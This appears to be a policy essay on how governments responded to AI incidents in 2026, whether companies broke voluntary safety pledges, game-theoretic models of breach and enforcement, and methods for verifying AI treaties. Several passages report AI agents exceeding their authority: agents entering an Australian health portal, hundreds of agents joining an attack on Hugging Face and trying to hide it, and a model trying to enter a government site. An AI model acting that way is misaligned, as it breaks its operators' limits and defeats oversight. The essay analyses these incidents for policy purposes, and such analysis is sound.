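The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reported that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began the investigation before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, so it does not seem to have been a reaction to the attack. The FTC also expects to examine the nonprofit METR,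 according to the same article.

The intrusions seem to have shaped what the FTC did next. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legally enforceable requests for information, about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Engadget reports that the FTC also asked for marketing materials. Public safety promises in those materials could become evidence of deception.

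The FTC is investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for possible unfair or deceptive acts, and the investigation can end in civil penalties, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). As of 1 October, the FTC had not disclosed whether it had found any violation. So far, the known burden on the companies is answering the FTC's questions, though uncertainty about the outcome may also affect their plans.

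On 14 October, eight American states (Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana) each sued OpenAI, accusing it of violating consumer-protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. The states mainly complain about ChatGPT's effect on children and other vulnerable users, but they also cite the cyber incidents as a sign of poor risk management, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had added protections for young users and would keep improving them.

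The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that, besides money, the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. This resembles the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't control, except that a judge would enforce it. A court may well refuse, since the remedy goes far beyond the harm to consumers at the centre of the suits. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states weren't going to "hold our breath" for federal legislation. California had also passed its law on audit standards in September, but that law sets rules for later audits and penalises nobody for an earlier intrusion.

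*Tech companies play whack-a-mole with rogue AI* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that South Korean President Lee Jae-myung spoke of "considerable public concern" after revelations that hackers had used an AI system. The hackers misused the AI on purpose, so the case is weaker evidence of how governments treat a company whose own agent gets out of control.

In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, the only new arrangement between governments. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The two countries also agreed to a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

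Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel on 10 November as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

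Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's announcement afterwards that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him adding that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The result he announced did not concern the incident channel, and it is not clear whether that channel has begun to operate.

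Even a working channel would depend on what companies tell their governments. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country would be a likely reason for an alert. He added that both governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be. If a company took 83 days to report an intrusion, as OpenAI did in Australia, an alert would come too late to calm a crisis.

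Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest September result may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. On that view, the channel is worth having to help avoid misunderstandings. It does not penalize a company or state that breaks a promise.

| Who acted | What they did | Known cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Banned Grok | Loss of access to users there |
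| Ofcom | Investigated X and pressed for changes to Grok | Changes to both services; no decision by mid-October |
| California's attorney general | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | A formal demand to stop |
| Australian government and Parliament | Criticised and questioned OpenAI, planned new laws | A public apology; no penalty expected |
| FTC | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Answering the demands; no published finding as of 1 October |
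| Eight US states | Sued OpenAI | Defending the suits; penalties undecided |
| United States and China | Agreed to set up an incident channel | None |

### Did these incidents break a commitment?

Most of the harm didn't clearly break an AI safety commitment. Just Security points out that xAI never joined the 2023 White House commitments. It signed the Seoul commitments, but they concern severe risks, and each company sets its own thresholds for what counts as severe. Governments at the summits mainly had weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in mind, so xAI could argue that its promise was about those risks. A critic could respond that producing sexualised images of children on a large scale is severe by any standard.

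The agent intrusions are closer to what the commitments cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Seoul text, which also applies to models that a company uses only internally. But reading aggregate health statistics probably doesn't cross a threshold for severe harm. The Hugging Face attack is more likely to have crossed one, since hundreds of agents took part and tried to hide what they had done. Even then, a critic would have to show that OpenAI judged the risk to be above its own threshold, or should have, and carried on anyway.

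OpenAI's delay in telling Australia, for which its executive apologised, is also hard to call a breach. Under the Seoul text, companies should share sensitive information with trusted actors such as their home government, and Australia is not OpenAI's home government. Developers should report incidents under the G7 code, but it sets no deadline. The White House accord addresses unintended hacking, but OpenAI signed it three months after its agent entered the portal.

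Anthropic's October incidents came to light after it had signed the accord, but that doesn't establish a breach either. The accord describes companies watching for this behaviour and correcting it, so a company that catches its model trying to enter a government site may be doing what it promised.

Albanese, Ofcom and the FTC gave reasons other than the Seoul commitments for acting. Albanese complained about unauthorised access and late notice, Ofcom relies on duties in the Online Safety Act, and the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive conduct. Officials may have raised the commitments with a company in private, or in a statement that got little attention.

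### National law or voluntary pledges?

National law may have enabled a response that multilateral pledges couldn't. Ofcom opened a formal investigation one week after first contacting X, because a statute gave it duties to enforce and the power to demand evidence. When parliamentarians asked about Gemini, the British government could cite only a voluntary text, and it repeated the same answer twice. The difference in harm between the two cases must explain some of the difference in response, but a minister who wanted to act on Gemini would have had no comparable procedure.

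National laws also had gaps. Ofcom couldn't investigate the images made in the Grok app, and Australia found no existing law that applied to the intrusion. Visible harm seems to have made governments willing to act, but their powers depended on existing laws. Where no law applied, ministers asked the company to cooperate and began drafting a new one.

The other reading is that people judged the companies by the pledges. Kwon apologised for a delay that apparently broke no law, so he accepted that OpenAI owed Australia more than the law required. The FTC's interest in marketing materials and the states' claim that OpenAI misled people about safety also depend on what the company had promised the public.

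This reading is partly right, but it gives the Seoul and White House texts too much credit. Companies that discovered a security problem were expected to tell the people affected long before the first AI summit. The states are suing over what OpenAI told users about ChatGPT. It is hard to find a response in 2026 that would clearly have been weaker without the Seoul commitments.

The summits may have had more influence through the institutions they encouraged. Australia endorsed the Seoul Declaration, which supported the creation of AI safety institutes, and its own institute helped run the review of the Medicare incident. But in the first days, when a minister's adviser asked Services Australia on 19 September whether it had involved the institute, it said it had not. The adviser suggested telling the institute early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

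X's dealings with Ofcom over a different problem suggest how a pledge and a law can work together. In May, X promised to review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours. It also agreed to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. The first report showed X meeting both targets, and Ofcom is checking the figures against its own tests. Ofcom is still concerned about how effectively X removes illegal material, which the review-time targets don't measure. X's pledge has numerical targets, regular reports, and a regulator that can fine the company. The Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, but they include no numerical targets or regular reports and appoint no regulator to check the results.

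## Why break a commitment, and why let a breach pass?

A company can save time or money by breaking a safety promise, and a government can avoid trouble by ignoring the breach. Simple models of these two decisions help explain why Mistral and Z.ai could go more than a year without publishing their promised frameworks and face no known response. The numbers in the examples are invented unless the text names a source.

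### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose a signatory cares only about its own costs and benefits. Let g be its gain from a breach, p the chance that someone detects the breach, q the chance that governments or other signatories respond once they know, and L the signatory's loss if they do. Its expected loss is p × q × L, so breaking the promise pays when

g > p × q × L

For example, a company might gain 100 by releasing a model without the tests it promised. The chance of detection is 0.8, the chance of a response to a detected breach is 0.1, and a response would cost the company 500. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 500 = 40, so its expected net gain is 60.

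| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of a response (q) | Expected loss | Better choice for a company that gains 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 40 | Break the promise |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50 | Break the promise |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 120 | Keep the promise |

Perfect detection raises the expected loss only to 50, because nine out of ten detected breaches still go unanswered. Raising the chance of a response to 0.3 makes keeping the promise worthwhile, and anything above 0.25 would be enough. A harsher penalty could also work, but at the original chances of detection and response, it would have to cost the company more than 1,250. Governments might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, which would lower the chance of a response again.

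No government appears to have demanded a correction in the disputes over Google, xAI and Anthropic. This suggests that q is close to zero for voluntary promises when the breach does no visible harm. We can infer little about p from these disputes, because nobody can count hidden breaches.

The size of the loss matters too. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't deter a company that stood to gain more than that, even if the state caught and fined it every time. The EU's maximum fine is much higher, so it could deter more profitable violations.

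The gain from breaking a commitment varies even more. A small risk of embarrassment may be enough to make a company publish a safety framework, but not to make it hold back a finished model, which would cost it far more. This fits the record, in which companies have published frameworks but loosened pledges to pause.

Competition can further raise the gain from breaking a commitment, especially for a company that is losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to skip safety in a game. Skipping safety earns a player more in every round, whatever the other player does, but the risk of losing everything builds up. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 each. Two who never do can expect 68 each before accounting for that risk, so they end up worse off than the safe pair once the risk passes about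 13 per cent.

The inequality leaves out bad publicity, which can hurt a company even if no government responds. If the company in the example lost 80 from publicity alone, its expected loss would be 0.8 × (80 + 0.1 × 500) = 104, and it would do better to keep the promise. Google named its testers belatedly, which suggests that publicity has some effect. Where it does, better detection helps more than the table suggests.

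### Why governments wait for one another

Responding to a breach takes staff time and may lead to a legal fight or sour relations with the company. Suppose these burdens amount to 10 units for the government that responds, while each of ten governments, including that one, gains 6 units because companies everywhere take their promises more seriously. The total gain of 60 would far exceed the burden of 10, but the government that responded would end up 4 worse off. Each government would therefore prefer another to act, and if they all reason this way, none will. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

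The governments could solve this problem by sharing the burden, since each would then give up 1 and gain 6. They would need to agree on this beforehand, but the Seoul commitments contain no such arrangement.

A government may also have enough at stake to act alone. Grok's images could harm citizens of Indonesia, Malaysia and other countries, which is probably part of why those governments moved against it without waiting for a joint response. A late model card does no particular harm to any one country, so the benefit of responding is shared among many countries, and each gains little. Having a regulator whose job is to respond also helps. Ofcom had a budget and a legal duty to protect British users, so it didn't need to ask whether Britain was doing more than its share.

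Fellow signatories have even less reason to respond. OpenAI could hardly have criticised Google for publishing a safety report 22 days late when it had just done the same with Deep Research. A company may also welcome a rival's breach, because that makes its own breaches easier to excuse. This is a problem for Trump's idea that the companies in the September accord would police each other.

### Motives in the documented cases

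Governments rarely explain why they stay silent about a breach, so the evidence on their motives is mostly indirect.

One possible motive for letting a breach pass is that a British minister who accuses Google of breaking a commitment could jeopardize the government's partnership with the company and UK AISI's access to its models. But the earliest public record of the partnership is from December 2025, five months after Feryal Clark's answers about Gemini, and no public evidence shows that it influenced her.

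There is better evidence of rivalry between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg's call for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". It also cites a congressional commission that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. A government that thinks this way will see a delay at one of its own companies as a gain for China, which gives it more reason to let a breach pass. Rendall and his co-authors think this view is mistaken, partly because China doesn't yet appear bent on such a race.

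Rivalry hasn't entirely stopped American officials from acting against AI companies, since the FTC is investigating several and eight states are suing OpenAI. Rivalry also gives governments less reason to protect foreign companies. Australia could criticise OpenAI without setting back an Australian competitor, though a smaller country may worry about how the US government will react.

Governments may also fear that signatories will leave. A company can leave a voluntary agreement at any time, and some have refused to join in the first place. Meta rejected the EU's code of practice, and neither Google nor Meta signed the Paris Call. A government that worked hard to bring a company in might decide that an unreliable signatory is better than none. This is plausible, but no government appears to have given it as a reason for staying silent. A company also has reasons to stay, because leaving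 would attract attention and wouldn't free it from Californian or European law.

### How slow detection weakens retaliation

States that sign an agreement deal with one another for years, so a state may keep its promise so that the others continue to cooperate. How well this works depends on how quickly the others notice a breach.

Take two states that have agreed to limit risky AI work. In each period, each state either keeps the agreement or breaks it. If one breaks it, the other carries on as before until it detects the breach and then stops keeping the agreement for good. The symbols are:

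- R: what each state gets in a period when both keep the agreement
- T: what a state gets in a period when it alone breaks the agreement
- P: what each state gets in a period when both break it
- k: the number of periods before the other state detects the breach and stops cooperating
- δ (delta): the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next period

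T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. A state that always keeps the agreement gets R in every period, which is worth R / (1 − δ) today. A state that breaks it gets T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth [(1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP] / (1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP, which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The discount factor must then be at least 0.5 if the other state detects a breach after one period, and at least 0.84 if detection takes four periods. An agreement with slow detection therefore holds only between states that care a great deal about the future.

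The discount factor also falls when a state doubts that the agreement will last. If there is a 20 per cent chance in each period that the agreement collapses for some other reason, δ can be at most 0.8. With detection after three periods, δᵏ is 0.51 and the agreement just holds. If detection takes four periods, δᵏ is 0.41 and a state does better by breaking the agreement.

This calculation is probably too optimistic about AI. It assumes that the cheating state returns to an equal footing once the other side finds out, but a few months of secret work could produce a lasting lead. The threat to stop cooperating forever is also hard to believe, because the state that carries it out gives up R and gets only P. After a small breach it might prefer to forgive, and a signatory that expects forgiveness can commit small breaches fairly safely. A threat of temporary retaliation is more believable but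 deters less.

### Voluntary pledges with penalties

Promises do little to deter unsafe development if breaking them goes unpunished. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that penalties should fall only on developers who break a promise they chose to make, because punishing all unsafe development, whether or not the developer promised anything, can go too far.

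In their model, two developers race for a large prize. In each round a developer can work safely, which is slower and costs extra, or unsafely, which is faster. Unsafe work also brings a risk of disaster, in which the developer loses everything it has gained. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, their formulas give three kinds of race:

- When the risk of disaster is below about 33 per cent, the developers do better as a group if they work unsafely, and they do.
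- Between about 33 and 78 per cent, they would do better as a group if they worked safely, but each is drawn towards unsafe work.
- Above about 78 per cent, they work safely without any outside pressure.

Only the middle range of risk needs enforcement, but nobody knows the true risk of a new technology early on. A regulator that punishes all unsafe work may solve the problem in the middle range while suppressing useful innovation in the low-risk range, which the researchers call over-regulation.

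They therefore let the developers make a pledge to each other before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that refuses can take risks without penalty. If a developer breaks the pledge, either the other developer or an outside institution such as the EU or the UN can slow it down. The other developer also slows itself by doing this.

The researchers then simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate the more successful strategies. Some developers refuse the pledge and take risks openly, some make it and cheat, some keep it and punish cheats, and some keep it but leave the punishing to others. The researchers call this last group second-order free-riders. These developers are in much the same position as the governments that wait for one another to respond.

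When the risk was low, developers that openly refused the pledge came to dominate, so useful innovation continued. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, developers that kept the pledge and punished cheats came to dominate. They worked safely only with partners that had also pledged, so developers that refused couldn't exploit them. Compared with punishing all unsafe work, the pledges avoided over-regulation at low risk and generally produced more safety in the middle range. An outside institution achieved similar results, though weaker penalties worked less well in the middle range.

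Cheats could survive when punishment was inefficient, for example when it slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. Han and colleagues conclude that signatories need an effective way to punish violations, and suggest damaging the violator's public reputation as one option.

The pledges in the paper's model carry penalties, unlike those made in Seoul, so the paper supports today's voluntary agreements less than its title might suggest. The Seoul pledges also apply regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic's rewritten policy is closer to the model in this respect, because it makes a pause depend partly on the company's lead over competitors, but it has no penalty for a competitor that cheats.

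The warning about over-regulation also depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the model, only the developers lose, so the benefit to society is the developers' combined winnings. If a disaster also harmed the public by as much as the developers lost, safe work would be better overall above a risk of about 17 per cent instead of 33. For the severe risks that governments discussed at the summits, where the public could lose far more than the companies, the range of risks at which unsafe work is worthwhile for society would be very small. The warning is more persuasive for ordinary commercial risks. The model is pure theory, so it provides no evidence of how often real companies cheat.

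### What players did in simulated AI races

Role-playing games offer some evidence of how people behave when they can break an agreement in secret. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies as they compete to build AI that could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

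Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and defections were common in those that did. After the teams reached an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity tried to cheat. One example is a Microsoft team that signs a treaty against risky research and continues it in secret.

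The teams playing companies often told governments how important safety was and then neglected it near the end of the race. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew about the dangers. The teams also rarely prioritized auditing the companies, despite all the deception.

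Agreements that the teams negotiated hastily at the end of a game tended to fail. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and then agreed on a treaty with rigorous verification. Pausing development before the most advanced stage also often led to a better result.

These findings are only suggestive. They rest mainly on the memories of three facilitators, who had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The designers built the game to explore races and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. A facilitator who privately offers a player the chance to cheat probably encourages cheating, and players don't face the lawsuits, elections or deaths that real leaders would. OpenAI's decision to delay a model around the end of September 2026 shows that real companies sometimes do what no team in the game did. However, that model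 was far less advanced than the AI in the game, and OpenAI was under investigation at the time.

### Would a superintelligence treaty enforce itself?

In the models so far, a signatory gains by breaking its promise while the others keep theirs. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this is wrong for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a treaty against building superintelligence would need little enforcement, because states that understood the dangers would not want to break it.

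The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. One counterargument is that, if this is true, a rival might attack before the project was finished. The state could also lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow the democracy that the state was racing to protect.

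On this view the two states face a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman illustrate with these payoffs:

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | Both get 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| State A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | Both get 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, but if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, A would do better by racing no matter what B did. In a trust dilemma, each state's main problem is convincing the other that it will hold back. Katzke and Futerman think that fairly imperfect verification could achieve this, and that the prospect of war with a rival "may be enforcement enough".

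Their payoffs support this. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability x can expect a payoff of 10x from holding back and 2x + (1 − x) from racing, so holding back is better when x is above 1/9.

But the result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. Katzke and Futerman say their argument works even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, the game is still a trust dilemma, but each state must now be at least 50 per cent sure that the other will hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also describes a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is worth 5, racing alone 3, and holding back alone 0. If racing together is worth 1, each state needs to be about 33 per cent sure.

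Other researchers think states face a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as depending on how capable its AI is compared with its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. Falling behind is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that division is right, a single agreement can involve both games. Companies may be happy to publish safety frameworks as long as their rivals do, yet still be tempted to release a dangerous model when a rival holds back.

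Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a way to test which view is right under given assumptions. They set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A state has no reason to cheat when

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the cheat wins < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The treaty is then stable as long as a state that cheats has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to about 56 per cent, and they say that cheating becomes extremely tempting. With winning still worth 2, a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe would bring the limit back to roughly 75 per cent.

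So a treaty could be stable even if some states don't believe that a race would be suicidal, which supports Katzke and Futerman. But it would still depend on fast detection. If the other side notices quickly, the cheat's chance of winning stays near 50 per cent, whereas a long head start could push it past the limit. Aarne and Petrie also admit that they treat defeat by a rival as just as bad as a catastrophe. A state would probably prefer defeat to extinction, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than their formula suggests.

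Katzke and Futerman also assume that states are rational and well informed, but Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to race for it. A government that believes in the military advantage but not in the loss of control is dangerous, because it would see a prisoner's dilemma even if the true situation were a trust dilemma. Trump's remark about winning AI suggests that a government could hold this combination of beliefs.

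Even a well-informed state might race. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with its own survival would go ahead. To change that decision, a treaty would have to bring the 20 per cent below 10, and verification would have to be good enough to convince the United States that it had.

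Their claim about enforcement is therefore too strong, though they make a good case that cooperation is possible. A treaty backed by the prospect of war does have an enormous penalty. But states might well doubt that anyone would go to war over a suspicious data centre, so milder responses to smaller breaches would help.

The argument is also narrower than it may seem. Katzke and Futerman apply it to a superintelligence project, which they think other states could distinguish from most civilian AI work. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail. The argument also treats each state as a single actor, although private companies do most of the work at the frontier. In Intelligence Rising, American companies often acted without their government's knowledge. Even a state that wanted to keep a treaty would have to enforce it against its own companies, which could gain a great deal by breaking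 it.

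## Can monitoring establish a breach in time to act?

Outsiders can quickly tell when a company hasn't published a document it promised, but they usually need the company's cooperation to learn how it trained or tested a model. Under a treaty between states, inspectors could start counting chips and interviewing staff today, but most technical methods for checking what the chips are doing need years of research. A breach may also be discovered too late to act on, especially if it happens at a small site or a rival can catch up quickly.

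### Reports from the companies themselves

Most of what outsiders know about company promises comes from the companies' own publications, so earlier and more specific disclosure would help. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that companies could carry out their Seoul commitments by disclosing details before a large training run, such as the expected dates, the computing power, a description of the data, the capability they expect, and the outside testers they have hired. Some of these figures can be checked against each other, since researchers can roughly predict a model's capability from the computing power and data used to train it. If a company expects modest capability from an enormous training run, a government could ask why.

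Naming the testers in advance would also have settled much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Belfield accepts that some of this information is commercially sensitive and should go only to governments. His list is a proposal, and the company would still supply the information. But several figures that have to match are harder to fake than one.

### The OECD's reporting framework

The OECD has run a reporting framework for the G7 code since February 2025. Organisations describe how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. According to the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They don't check whether the answers are true, so a company that described tests it had never run would pass.

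The framework has a mild penalty, which the G7 code lacks. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for missing an annual report, giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. Removal would count as loss of a benefit, the fifth step on the response scale, although the benefit is small. The OECD's staff don't look for false reports, so someone else would probably have to discover them.

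Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in the first round, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Amazon had also committed to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports for the round.

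The OECD launched a simpler version in May 2026, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it. The list in OECD (2026) includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. The four missing companies can still report at any time, and Anthropic and Google have reported before. Meta and xAI aren't named among the first-round participants, but the published lists are incomplete.

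Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025 in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States and none from China or France, so neither Z.ai nor Mistral had taken part by then. Organisations answered 39 questions in reports of 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen reports described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one focused mainly on models.

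This makes the reports a poor way to establish a breach. A general account of how a company tests its models can't show whether it tested a particular model before release. Bogen and her co-authors think public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure good risk management, and they recommend stronger checks on the information in the reports. They also found that writing the reports helped some organisations internally.

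### Testers, auditors and embedded evaluators

A government institute that tests a model could find a dangerous ability that the company had missed or denied, or show that the safeguards don't work. But UK AISI depends on companies for access, and ministers won't say which models it can test, so the public may never learn of a breach it finds. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can fine a company for refusing access.

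An outside auditor looks at the company's procedures as well as its models. The auditor could find, for example, that staff skipped a test the safety framework requires. Under the September accord, however, the company chooses the auditor, who reports to the company's board.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator present during training could notice months before release that a model has crossed a threshold. That would help most with the promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous, which outsiders can hardly check today.

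The usefulness of embedded evaluators will depend on the terms they work under. If the company can dismiss them, limit what they see or stop them from speaking to a government, they may know about a breach but be unable to establish it publicly.

| Source of information | Breach it could reveal | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|
| Company publications | A missing or late document, a changed threshold | The company |
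| OECD reports | A missing annual report, a conflict with other evidence | The company writes the answers |
| Government testing | A dangerous ability or a failed safeguard | Usually the company; in the EU, the Commission can demand access |
| Outside auditors | Skipped tests or weak internal controls | The company that hires them |
| Embedded evaluators | A crossed threshold during development | The company, unless the terms protect the evaluators |

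### How inspectors could verify a treaty

States have more to fear from a hidden breach than readers of a model card do, because a rival that cheats could gain a military advantage. Treaty researchers therefore assume that a government may deceive inspectors. They focus on computing power because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than algorithms or data.

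Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a simple way to begin monitoring. Each state declares its data centres, and inspectors visit them, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. New chips also have to be tracked from the factory, or a state could fill a secret data centre with uncounted chips. A more advanced method would locate each chip by how quickly it responds to servers around the world. This would spare states the visits, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

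The inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. One method is compute accounting, which checks how the available chip-hours were used. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator submits a log, and inspectors confirm that permitted work used 6.8 million chip-hours. If a prohibited training run needs 3 million, the remaining 0.4 million aren't enough. But eight such data centres would together have 3.2 million unexplained chip-hours, so inspectors must also consider whether several sites could train a model together.

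To confirm the log, inspectors can re-run a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. They would need a computing cluster that both states trust not to leak secrets. They would also need the same work to give the same result each time it is run. It often doesn't, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues identify six such obstacles to repeating a trained model's outputs and think fairly simple methods could remove each one.

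Scher and Thiergart also see promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links internally but only a slow link to the outside. It could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any of the operator's code.

### Six layers of verification

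Baker and his co-authors divide verification into four tasks. The first two concern declared work. Inspectors must confirm that models and their outputs came from the declared process, and that the models have the properties the treaty requires. The third task concerns hidden work in known data centres, and the fourth concerns hidden work in secret ones. The paper, an early working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed, proposes six layers for carrying out these tasks.

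| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their activity | Some features are common, but not yet secure enough against states |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use and similar signals to estimate how much work the chips did | Needs research and new equipment |
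| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Could begin with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could begin with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Already in use for other agreements |

Each layer is meant to catch violations that the others miss. If each of three layers had a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. That low figure depends on the failures being independent, however. A state that frightened its engineers into silence could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

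The paper suggests ways to make this harder. Every relevant employee could visit the inspectors privately for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. Defeating the technical layers could also require rare experts. One academic told the researchers that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including graduate students, so inspectors might be able to offer most of the leading ones a chance to talk.

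Monitoring that relies on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, is the most readily available kind but the hardest to evaluate, because nobody knows how many insiders would speak up. Scher and Thiergart expect these two methods to be effective, but say that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure device for existing chips in under two years.

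A state can probably make up for missing monitoring technology by giving inspectors more access, so a treaty wouldn't have to wait for better devices. But access is what rivals are least willing to give, since an inspector who can look for violations can also look for secrets. The states that trust each other least therefore have the greatest need for the technology that is still unfinished.

Other methods don't require the suspected state's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, whistleblowers, electricity use, customs records and financial records. It also describes how a state might evade them, for example by putting a data centre underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water, or by building it inside a power plant.

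### What to do with an ambiguous signal

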